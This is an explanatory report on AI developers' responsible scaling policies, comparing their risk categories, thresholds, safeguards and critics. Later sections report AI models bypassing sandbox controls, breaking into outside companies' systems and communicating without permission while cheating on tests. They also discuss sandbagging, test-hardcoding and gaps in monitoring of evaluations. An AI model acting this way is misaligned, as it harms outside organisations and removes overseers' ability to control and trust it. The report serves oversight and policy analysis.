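# Responsible scaling policies: how their risk categories and thresholds work, and whether they are too coarse

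## What a responsible scaling policy is

A responsible scaling policy is a document in which an AI developer states which dangerous abilities it will look for in its models and which protections it will adopt when a model has them. Scaling, in the industry, means making models more capable, chiefly by training them with more computing power. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023 under the title Responsible Scaling Policy. In this report, RSP refers only to Anthropic's document. OpenAI's equivalent is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework.

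The policies mostly deal with catastrophes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest version, gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples, and leaves lesser harms to the company's usage policy and other work. A few companies include a wider range of harms. Cohere and NVIDIA also cover harms such as unlawful discrimination, as METR noted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and it helped invent these policies.

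### The basic terms

Most of the policies rest on if-then commitments: if a model can do X, then safeguards Y must be in place. The usual example is a malicious person with an undergraduate science degree and no expert to consult, who asks a chatbot for help at each stage of making and releasing a dangerous pathogen. This person would very probably fail without the chatbot, but might succeed with a sufficiently capable model.

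That story is a threat model, a specific account of who causes a harm, by which steps, and what the AI system contributes. It belongs to a broader risk category, biological weapons, which can include several threat models. Anthropic, for instance, sets separate thresholds for the novice who makes a known weapon and the well-funded team that designs a new one.

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which the developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic sets its threshold for novices at a model that can significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential, and use them. Researchers call this help uplift, meaning how much better people perform a dangerous task with the model than without it. A model that only repeats what a search engine would find provides very little uplift.

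Safeguards come in two kinds. Deployment safeguards limit what users can get out of a model. Anthropic relies on classifiers to guard against novices. These are separate AI programs that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic grants exemptions to trusted users, and it pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's restrictions. Security safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the classifiers.

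The promises are conditional so that a company can prepare for a danger without first settling when, or whether, it will arrive. Announcing version 3.0 of its RSP, Anthropic (2026) described the problem as handling risks that do not exist when the company writes the policy but could emerge quickly. In 2023 language models were essentially chat windows, but by early 2026 they browsed the web, ran code and operated computers. Someone who thinks the danger is remote can also agree to a conditional promise, since it requires little unless the ability appears. The drawback is that the policy then depends heavily on someone being able to tell when the condition has been met.

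### From category to decision

In working order, a policy runs from category to threshold, then to test, safeguard and decision.

The developer first chooses its risk categories. For each category, its staff write threat models and derive thresholds from them. Google DeepMind describes this derivation most explicitly. Its staff trace the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then define the threshold as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to do so. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the company's threat models.

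Developers then test the model, typically before release and often during training and after release too. In biology, experts may write questions and compare the model's answers with those of specialists, or researchers may run uplift trials, measuring how novices do with the model's help. Testers have to draw out everything the model can do, because a half-hearted effort would make a dangerous model look safe. Many of these are rule-out tests, meant to show that a model is clearly below the threshold.

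A threshold does not have to depend on the test of any single model, though. In November 2026 Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this determination on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the RSP allows Anthropic to count expected as well as observed acceleration.

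The threshold then determines the safeguards. Until version 3.0, Anthropic grouped its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-2 as the ordinary set and ASL-3 as a stricter one for more capable models. It left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about such models. OpenAI has two thresholds in each category, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, while one that reaches Critical needs them during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

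Anthropic went through the whole sequence for biology in May 2025, when it switched on the ASL-3 safeguards. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), it acted because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, although it had not shown that its model was dangerous. Holden Karnofsky helped devise these policies in 2023 and later led the drafting of version 3.0 at Anthropic, so this is an insider's account, though he writes in his own name.

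The last step is to decide whether to release the model, hold it back or stop developing it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. The decision needs explicit approval from the board and the trust only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a company's own models add little to the danger that other developers' models already create. Outside reviewers may comment, and in some circumstances Anthropic must invite them to, but they have no veto. The people who decide whether a model is safe enough therefore work for the company that wants to sell it, which matters whenever a policy leaves room for judgement.

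### Origin and spread

In September 2023, ARC Evals (now METR) published a blog post setting out the motivation and basic structure of a responsible scaling policy. Anthropic had released RSP 1.0 a few days earlier, and ARC Evals disclosed in the post that it had helped write that policy, as the Federation of American Scientists recounted in *Scaling AI Safely* (2024). ARC Evals presented the idea as a middle way between people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and people who thought it was too early to worry.

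Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy of this kind, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. The Federation of American Scientists found the framework structurally similar to the ARC Evals outline despite the new terminology, and preferred OpenAI's name because, in its view, "responsible scaling" assumes that scaling will happen. Anthropic says that Google DeepMind also adopted a broadly similar framework within a few months.

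Governments then took an interest, and at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies. Four more joined later. By December 2025 METR counted twelve companies that had published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. All twelve described deployment safeguards, but METR found that only nine of the policies included capability thresholds, nine included conditions for halting a release, and eight included conditions for halting development.

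Responsible scaling policies began as a voluntary practice but are now partly required by law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework for catastrophic risk. Anthropic addresses such requirements in a separate document and still describes its RSP as voluntary.

### The four purposes

Anthropic set out its original hopes for the RSP in February 2026, two and a half years after the first version, under four headings.

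The RSP was meant to be an internal forcing function, a public goal that pushes an organisation to finish work it might otherwise put off. If a model cannot launch without certain safeguards, everybody who wants the launch has a reason to help with them. This matters because the work involves many parts of a company. To make a model resist jailbreaks, engineers must build classifiers into the production systems, other staff must handle customers whose innocent requests get blocked, and partners who offer the model on their own platforms must run the same protections. Karnofsky argues that this can work without an ironclad promise, as long as the company would be embarrassed to miss a standard it had itself associated with safety.

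Anthropic also hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have better safeguards instead of cutting them to save time. Other developers would copy the RSP, and the copies might become industry standards or inform legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says the phrase means setting an example and letting market-like pressure push others to follow it, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies soon become much more interested in the practice.

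The thresholds were also meant to build consensus about risk. If a model became able to support the production of a biological weapon from start to finish, Anthropic would apply its own safeguards, then take its evidence to other companies and governments and urge them to act too. On this view, a threshold agreed in advance would make the evidence harder to dismiss.

The remaining purpose was to prepare for joint action with governments. Anthropic expected that some later thresholds would require protections that no single company could provide, such as safeguards that could withstand a state's intelligence services. It hoped that by then the dangers would be obvious to everyone and governments would help.

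Consensus and joint action both require evidence that convinces outsiders a threshold has been crossed, and Anthropic has not had such evidence in biology. Its models do well enough on quick tests that the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't establish that it is high. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". In 2026, it judged that the RSP had worked as a forcing function and had encouraged other companies to adopt similar standards, but had done much less to produce agreement about risk, and that governments had moved slowly.

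Karnofsky recalls original goals close to those Anthropic gives, but he puts more weight on using the policies as a testbed for regulation. He says a substantial voluntary pause in AI development was not a core goal, although many early critics attacked the policies as an unrealistic plan for achieving one.

### The escape clause

In a 2023 post, ARC Evals suggested that companies write some flexibility into their policies, because if cautious developers slowed down while incautious ones continued, the incautious ones could end up with the most advanced AI. Karnofsky reproduces this passage and labels it an escape clause.

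The clause allowed a developer, in some scenarios, to keep scaling past its own limits if it believed that the risks from other developers' scaling were unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to keep working with governments on immediate limits that would bind every developer, including itself. It would also have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe, and continue testing for dangerous capabilities throughout.

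Karnofsky now thinks this language assumed too much, namely that companies would reach a recognisable line early enough to avoid imposing serious risk but late enough for a campaign for global action to have a realistic chance. He would tone down the talk of immediate danger, but he stands by the underlying idea that responsible developers should not slow down alone while others refuse to.

Readers of the RSP could easily have concluded that Anthropic had bound itself. The first version committed the company to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened by describing the RSP as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if competitors did not make similar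 ones, but Karnofsky concedes that the company is responsible for the belief that it had bound itself. It dropped the unconditional form of the promise in version 3.0.

### Versions of the RSP

Anthropic has changed the RSP so often that a claim about it means little without a version number. Anthropic (2026) keeps the current and past versions on its policy page, with the date each took effect.

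| Version | Effective date |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 |

The first version lasted almost thirteen months, but all five 2026 versions came out within twenty weeks. Version 3.4 was still the latest in mid-November 2026, when Zinner found that the newest dated entry on the policy page was a risk report from August.

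### Two objections

Critics who find the policies too coarse make two complaints. One is that companies test for the dangers in a fixed set of categories and may not examine a harm that fits none of them. The Federation of American Scientists raised an early form of this complaint in 2024, when it judged that the first policies from Anthropic and OpenAI dealt poorly with structural risks, which build up from many AI systems acting across society.

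The other complaint is that levels and pass/fail thresholds omit much of the reasoning behind a decision. A company may have a lot of conflicting evidence about a model, but a verdict of "below the threshold" doesn't show how close the call was or which assumptions decided it.

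## Which risks the policies track and how those are chosen

All five companies below track biological and chemical weapons, but they agree much less on which other risks to track. Four have a threshold for cyberattacks, and only Google DeepMind has one for manipulation.

| Policy | Weapons | Cyberattacks | Automated AI research | Misalignment | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, RSP 3.4 (July 2026) | Chemical and biological, in two rows | No | Yes, along with other key fields | Yes | No |
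| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical; nuclear and radiological under study | Yes | Yes, as "AI self-improvement" | Under study | No; dropped in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3 (September 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | Yes | Yes | Yes, as an exploratory approach | Yes |
| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework (2025) | CBRN | Yes | Yes | No | No |
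| Meta, Frontier AI Framework 1.1 (2025) | Chemical and biological | Yes | No | No | No |

"Under study" means OpenAI is researching the risk but has set no threshold for it. The entries for Google DeepMind, Amazon and Meta describe their policies as of December 2025, when METR compared them, and the companies may have revised them since.

OpenAI's entry may not last long either. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting its framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It was still applying the framework on September 1, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

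### Anthropic's four rows

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, lists the risks in a four-row table. Two rows cover chemical and biological weapons, one for novices with known weapons and the other for well-funded teams designing new ones. Without AI help, such a team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic has in mind weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

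Anthropic's policy lists misaligned AI in high-stakes settings as a separate risk. A misaligned system pursues goals that its developer did not intend. Anthropic worries about sabotage by systems that people rely on heavily and trust with sensitive assets. For now, the most likely setting is an AI company, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

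The remaining row, automated research and development, covers AI that could replace large teams of top researchers, or dramatically speed up their work, in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. Anthropic currently tests only for AI research. It considers this field easier to assess than the others, and faster AI progress could bring on all the other threats very quickly.

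The policies track sabotage and automated research mostly because both make other catastrophes more likely. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) estimates that if sabotage raised the probability of a global catastrophe by half, its expected harm would be about half that of the catastrophe. For example, if sabotage raised the probability from 2% to 3%, it would add one percentage point, which is half the original risk.

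In each Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months, Anthropic must cover at least the threats in these four rows and explain how it decided which threats to assess.

### Cyberattacks

RSP 3.4 has no row for cyberattacks, so a model cannot cross a threshold in the policy through hacking ability alone. The policy covers hacking mainly as a means to something else. Anthropic counts inserting and exploiting security vulnerabilities among the ways a model could commit sabotage, and many of the RSP's safeguards are meant to stop hackers from stealing model weights.

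Anthropic leaves offensive cyber operations out of its voluntary thresholds but covers them in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to comply with California's Senate Bill 53, together with CBRN weapons, sabotage and loss of control. In June 2026, when Anthropic (2026) proposed legislation for frontier developers, it also named offensive cyber operations as one of four risk categories that the obligations should focus on.

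The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds this treatment of cyberattacks odd, although he understands the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own. Another blog analysis, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that cyber has no chapter or rating in the August report but led to more of the report's changes than anything else.

### How Anthropic chooses

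Anthropic keeps its list short on purpose. It expects close work on a few risks to produce stronger safeguards, some of which will carry over to other risks, while a long list would spread its staff thin. Anthropic gives these criteria for choosing:

- The threat should combine high potential damage with high likelihood. Anthropic sometimes estimates expected damages, meaning probability times size, and sometimes reasons informally.
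- AI should have a clear role in the danger, beyond what other technologies and background conditions already contribute.
- The scenario should survive a comparison with history. Anthropic gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or not very damaging, unless it has a specific reason to expect AI to change the pattern.
- Anthropic also considers whether work on one threat would help with others, and how much warning it would get. It is more inclined to focus on prevention when a threat would be hard to see coming.

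These are considerations to weigh, and a threat does not have to satisfy all of them, so an outsider can't tell from them exactly why cyberattacks fell short. The warning criterion may be part of the reason. Cyberattacks happen all the time, so defenders would probably notice smaller AI-assisted attacks before a disastrous one, whereas a novel pathogen might cause a disaster without warning.

### How bad a harm has to be

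Anthropic puts no number on "catastrophic risk". It uses the term in its plain meaning and declines to adopt any particular statutory definition.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. California's Senate Bill 53 sets a far lower threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A chemical attack that killed 200 people with a model's expert help would count under the California law, but it would fall below OpenAI's figure for deaths and probably well short of what Anthropic has in mind.

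Anthropic studies some of the lesser harms that the RSP leaves out. Its Safeguards researchers work on child safety, political bias, self-harm and the encouragement of users' delusions, and its Economic Index tracks AI's effects on jobs. Its Usage Policy sets the rules for customers. The version in effect since November 12, 2026 prohibits deceptive campaigns of any kind, including building tools for influence operations, according to Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* (2026). It also restricts election interference, weapons development and unauthorised surveillance.

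The Usage Policy and the RSP both cover some subjects, such as weapons, but the Usage Policy limits what customers may do, while the RSP's safeguards depend on the model's capabilities.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI tracks three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability must meet all five of OpenAI's criteria to qualify.

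The risk that a novice makes a known pathogen with a model's help meets all of OpenAI's criteria. Mass persuasion, such as a propaganda campaign that swings an election, fits them much less well. The judgements on persuasion below illustrate the criteria and are not OpenAI's.

| Criterion | Requirement | Novice with a known pathogen | Mass persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path leads from the capability to severe harm | Passes: the model coaches the novice through each stage | Passes, but by a longer path through votes or unrest |
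| Measurable | Tests can closely track the potential for the harm | Passes: experts can test a model's knowledge and practical advice | Doubtful: a test can show that a model changes minds, but not that it would swing an election |
| Severe | The harm reaches OpenAI's figures for deaths, injuries or economic damage | Passes: an epidemic could do this | Doubtful: damage to a democracy is hard to count in deaths or dollars |
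| Net new | Nobody could cause the harm at that scale, at that cost or with those skills using the tools of about 2021 | Passes: the novice would very probably have failed alone | Doubtful: governments already ran influence campaigns, though AI makes them cheaper |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it | Passes: an epidemic is very hard to stop once it spreads | Usually fails: opinions shift gradually, and opponents have time to respond |

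Whether a risk is "net new" depends heavily on who the attacker is. A trained virologist could already make some dangerous pathogens in 2021, but a novice making them would be net new.

The last criterion is the hardest for persuasion to meet. It also excludes slow harms, however large, including most of the structural risks that the Federation of American Scientists thought the early policies neglected.

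### The research categories

OpenAI puts some risks that do not meet all five criteria on a second list. It calls these research categories, and OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* names five:

- Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.
- Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance, for instance on a safety test.
- Autonomous replication and adaptation is the ability of a model to keep itself running, copy itself and acquire resources.
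- Undermining safeguards includes deceiving overseers and planting weaknesses in safety code.
- Nuclear and radiological capabilities would help someone obtain or build such weapons.

OpenAI is developing threat models and tests for all of these risks. Until it moves a risk to the tracked list, that risk has no High or Critical threshold, so a bad test result does not automatically trigger a safeguard.

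A model that was good at sandbagging could deliberately fail the tests for biology or hacking, so OpenAI's findings in the tracked categories are only as reliable as its ability to rule out sandbagging.

Anthropic also demoted autonomous replication from a threshold in its first RSP to a checkpoint in version 2.0. Reaching a checkpoint prompts more testing and faster preparation of stronger safeguards. The company had concluded that the abilities it originally had in mind would not need ASL-3 protection. It had included them partly to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats.

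### What happened to persuasion

The trial framework that OpenAI published in December 2023 covered four risk categories: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI dropped the persuasion category in April 2025. By then, its recent models had reached "medium" risk in that category, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

OpenAI now handles persuasion through restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, investigations that detect and disrupt influence operations, and its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Most of this concerns what people do with a model after release. Under the old framework, OpenAI also measured how persuasive a model was before release, and a high enough score could have kept it from being released.

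European rules have partly brought back the subject of harmful manipulation. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must assess it as one of four specified risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's public summary of its safety measures under that code.

### Where the companies disagree

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked risks, Google DeepMind added a manipulation threshold for models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. The two companies seem to disagree about whether persuasion can do enough damage, suddenly enough, to need its own threshold, rather than about whether models can persuade people.

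The disagreement over misalignment has more to do with measurement. OpenAI will not track a risk until it can test for it, so sandbagging and the undermining of safeguards remain among its research categories. Anthropic leans towards prevention when early warning signs are hard to get, so the difficulty of testing for a threat can be a reason to include it. Anthropic's approach seems better suited to a model that might hide what it can do, but its threshold is vaguer. A model meets it once it is "plausible" that the model could carry out serious sabotage.

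Google DeepMind has levels for instrumental reasoning, meaning a model's ability to reason about its own situation well enough to undermine human control, but it describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory.

Misalignment can hold up an OpenAI model even though it is not one of the company's tracked categories. In July 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, OpenAI says it requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and a safety review before a model advances from research to internal use and then to release.

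The companies also disagree, to a lesser extent, about nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind and Amazon group them with chemical and biological weapons, while OpenAI is still studying them. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for the development of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The table rows in RSP 3.4 cover only chemical and biological weapons, but Anthropic's compliance framework covers all four kinds.

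### Grading the model or grading each category

A company can give a model one overall grade or a separate grade for each risk category. A single grade is easy to communicate, but it can require safeguards that are needed for only one of the model's abilities.

In Anthropic's first RSP, an AI Safety Level described the whole model as well as its safeguards, so people spoke of an "ASL-3 model". In version 2.0 Anthropic redefined the levels to mean only groups of safeguards, which allowed it to match them to specific capabilities.

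OpenAI's trial framework combined the two approaches. The company scored each category from low to critical, before and after safeguards. It could release a model only if every category scored medium or below after safeguards, so the worst score decided the outcome. In 2025 OpenAI dropped the distinction between low and medium but kept a separate grade for each category. Astra's Critical rating is for cybersecurity and does not measure the model's ability in biology.

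Anthropic's Risk Reports also rate each threat separately. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low, and the risks from sabotage and from known chemical and biological weapons as very low but not negligible. It rated the risk from new chemical and biological weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty. By August it had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from very low to low, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*.

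The RSP also requires an overall assessment, which can't be a simple sum of the ratings because the threats affect each other. In February, Anthropic judged that all four risks were low and that the benefits of continuing its work outweighed them. But it found acceleration difficult to analyse, and cautioned that if AI speeds up AI research, the other dangers could arrive sooner than their separate ratings suggest.

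## The objection that fixed categories narrow the threats considered

A company that tests its models for three or four dangers can miss a fifth. The argument that the policies make this more likely has four steps:

1. A policy lists a few threats.
2. Staff, tests and money go to the listed threats, because a launch can depend on them.
3. Threats that are diffuse, slow, hard to measure or not yet imagined get less attention.
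4. When a model passes the listed tests, people take the result to mean that it is safe.

Companies keep their lists of risk categories short on purpose, so nobody disputes the first step of the objection. The rest is a claim about how people behave, which reading the policies can't settle. Several incidents in 2026, in which AI agents broke into real outside systems during testing, provide better evidence.

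### What the critics said

An early critic on an internet forum divided catastrophic AI risks into four kinds: misuse, accidents, structural risks and agentic risks, in which a system pursues its own goals. The critic accused Anthropic of designing its RSP with only misuse and autonomous replication in mind. An Anthropic employee, speaking personally, replied that the company had considered all four. The employee saw accidents and agentic risks as two ends of one spectrum and pointed to Anthropic's technical research on both, but conceded that the RSP put less emphasis on accidents. Accidents depend heavily on how customers use a model, and the employee knew of no good way to test for them before release.

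The critic then explained that the complaint was about which risks the RSP explicitly listed, and that Anthropic's staff had obviously thought about others. This narrower complaint was correct at the time. It also matters more, because staff can worry about a threat for years without any rule requiring the company to act on it.

Another forum commenter compared fixing known problems to "training on the test set". Engineers who check their safeguards against the problems they built them for will be overconfident, as a student would be after practising on the actual exam questions. The commenter thought that work on specific problems was much better than nothing, but expected regulation based on it to adapt only to dangers for which there was concrete new evidence. One possible remedy was to keep some known problems secret from the people designing the safeguards. If the safeguards still dealt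 with those problems, there would be more reason to trust them against problems that nobody had thought of.

Critics also worried that these lists group the worst threats with less serious ones. In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, an online dialogue from before OpenAI published its framework, one participant asked whether it was bad to lump takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, together with misuse that might be less dangerous. A company could then get credit for guarding against misuse while its plans for preventing takeover stayed vague. The participant also saw a possible advantage in grouping them, since some countermeasures might work against both.

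The same participant was not very worried about unknown threats. They saw AI systems interfering with their own evaluations as a bigger problem, but thought testers could mostly deal with it by checking whether a model was capable of interfering. The other participant was more sceptical, and feared that outsiders would end up committed to letting a company scale once it had gamed some safety benchmark. They thought benchmarks might work on a typical system, but that companies with billions of dollars at stake would try to get their own systems past the test.

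### Slow and structural harms

Anthropic's list partly covers concentration of power. Its RSP 3.4 mentions "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power" in the row on automated research. For models past the threshold in that row, Anthropic recommends that every developer be able to show that its insiders, including the chief executive, could not use AI to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic also plans to log all its critical development work and have AI search the logs for worrying behaviour by employees and models.

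These provisions mostly target a sudden jump in ability. If a few companies gradually took over much of the economy using models that were each only slightly better than the last, none of the four rows would necessarily apply.

In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that its threshold would not be met if AI made research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace of progress stayed constant or slowed for other reasons. The threshold is meant to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement. That makes sense for detecting an explosion in AI progress, but it is not much use against a gradual loss of human control. People could hand over more and more of the research at a steady pace, and the threshold would apply only once models could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost.

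OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes loss of control as a category, but defines it as the inability to direct, modify or shut down a model. This definition would not cover a society that could no longer manage without AI models, if those models were still obedient.

The usual reply is that no company can solve structural problems alone. OpenAI gave a similar reason for dropping persuasion from its framework, saying it believes many of the problems need society-wide solutions. The Anthropic employee agreed that a single company couldn't solve structural risks, but mentioned one feature of the first RSP that was supposed to help. When Anthropic assessed how much danger a model added, it didn't compare the model with other companies' models. Otherwise, once one company released a model that was good at hacking, every other company could release an equally good one and claim it added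 no danger.

Versions of this rule survive. Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of the baseline, and OpenAI uses the tools of 2021. But both companies also allow the opposite argument. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided it says so publicly, stays more protective than the competitor and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic may argue from marginal risk if its board approves. The one structural protection the employee could cite is therefore weaker than it was, and the objection is mostly right about slow harms.

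### Harm before release

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, including a research model it did not intend to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face. No human directed them to. They were largely trying to cheat on their test problems, and most of the problems they discussed with each other were ones no OpenAI model had ever solved.

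OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reported that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April, and nobody had noticed them. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left them connected. The oldest of the three models carried on after recognising that it had reached a real company, while the newest stopped.

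Anthropic later found a fourth incident, also in a test that the same partner had built, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that reached the open internet*. OpenAI also kept finding more, and by late September it had published reports on nine cases of misaligned behaviour, most of them from training, according to the newsletter *Last Week in AI #345* (2026).

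Several policy categories came close to covering these events.

| Category | Where it appears | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as a tracked category | Well. OpenAI warns of models that can bypass sandboxes and monitoring, but at the High level it requires safeguards against misalignment only for large-scale internal deployment |
| Long-range autonomy; undermining safeguards | The same framework, as research categories | The descriptions fit closely, but neither category has a threshold |
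| Loss of control | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Evading a developer's controls fits the definition, but most of the tiers are exploratory, and the framework covers internal use only "in some cases" |
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Anthropic's RSP 3.4 | Partly. The behaviour is relevant, but the models were in test environments, without the sensitive access that the threshold describes |

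A sandbox is an isolated computing environment for running a model safely. More than a year before the incident, OpenAI wrote in its framework that a model able to act on its own for long periods and bypass such controls could compromise the company's ability to deal with every other risk.

But OpenAI had not protected the tests themselves. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says it had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest activities. Anthropic describes a similar gap in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had worked on monitoring and security for months, at one point moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but had overlooked evaluations, especially those that outside partners ran.

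Both companies' attention was narrow, much as the objection predicts, but they had neglected a kind of activity rather than a kind of danger. They already knew about the danger and were looking for hacking ability when the incidents happened, so adding a fifth or sixth category to the policies would probably not have helped.

The way OpenAI classified misbehaviour is better evidence for the critics. According to SiliconANGLE, the company said it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question" to write about in publications. It treated some of its agents' activity on a wiki this way, but handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident. In late May, one of its teams had also seen agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand how significant this was.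 If staff thought of misalignment mainly as a subject for research, they may have treated an emergency as a finding to write up. OpenAI does not say this, however, and blames weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings.

A category can also be defined too narrowly. In a 2025 pilot report on sabotage, Anthropic left out broader misalignment, including test-hardcoding, in which a model writes code to pass particular tests without solving the problem. A year later, Anthropic suspected that cheating of this general kind had contributed to its incidents. To investigate, its researchers trained a model on 80 tasks they knew a model could cheat on. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack outside systems. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree.

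If Anthropic's suspicion is right, a fault that looked too minor for the sabotage analysis led to behaviour serious enough to include in it. Anthropic had been building tools to detect cheating since Claude Sonnet 3.7, and in April 2026 it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month while staff repaired them. They flagged more than 10% of the tasks as faulty. The sabotage report, however, did not connect this work to catastrophic risk.

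### Combinations of abilities

A model could stay below every threshold and still be dangerous because of how its abilities combine. For example, a model that is mediocre at hacking, fairly persuasive in writing, and highly persistent might eventually get into a hospital's network by persuading an employee to help, even though no single test had produced an alarming result.

Anthropic's incidents were a bit like this. At least one of the models was very good at hacking, but the incidents didn't require that skill. The models got in with basic techniques and found no complex vulnerabilities. It mattered more that they were persistent and mistook their targets for part of the exercise. A threshold set at expert-level hacking would be a poor guide to this kind of harm.

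At OpenAI, agents that should have been working separately shared their discoveries and divided up the work. OpenAI says this made them far more capable than any one of them would have been alone. Testing a single agent could badly underestimate what such a group can do.

OpenAI's framework has rules for some combinations. If a model is rated High or Critical in a tracked category and also shows long-range autonomy, OpenAI must report on its safeguards against misalignment. If the model can undermine safeguards, or tends to, the case for its safety must still hold. Both rules apply only to models rated High or Critical, so they don't cover a model whose abilities are all moderate.

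OpenAI's definition of autonomous replication leaves another gap because it excludes replication that relies on an ability from a tracked category, such as hacking. OpenAI presumably did this to avoid counting the same risk twice. A model that used moderate hacking skills to spread would then fall outside the definition and below the cybersecurity threshold.

Individual actions can combine in the same way. When OpenAI gave its staff a model designed to work for long periods, it found that it had to check what a whole sequence of actions was working towards, as well as whether each action was allowed. It paused internal use of the model after several incidents and rebuilt its monitoring to follow whole sequences. The thresholds in its framework still apply to one category at a time.

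Anthropic's overall risk assessment could in principle consider any combination, but somebody at the company would have to think of it first.

### Which replies hold

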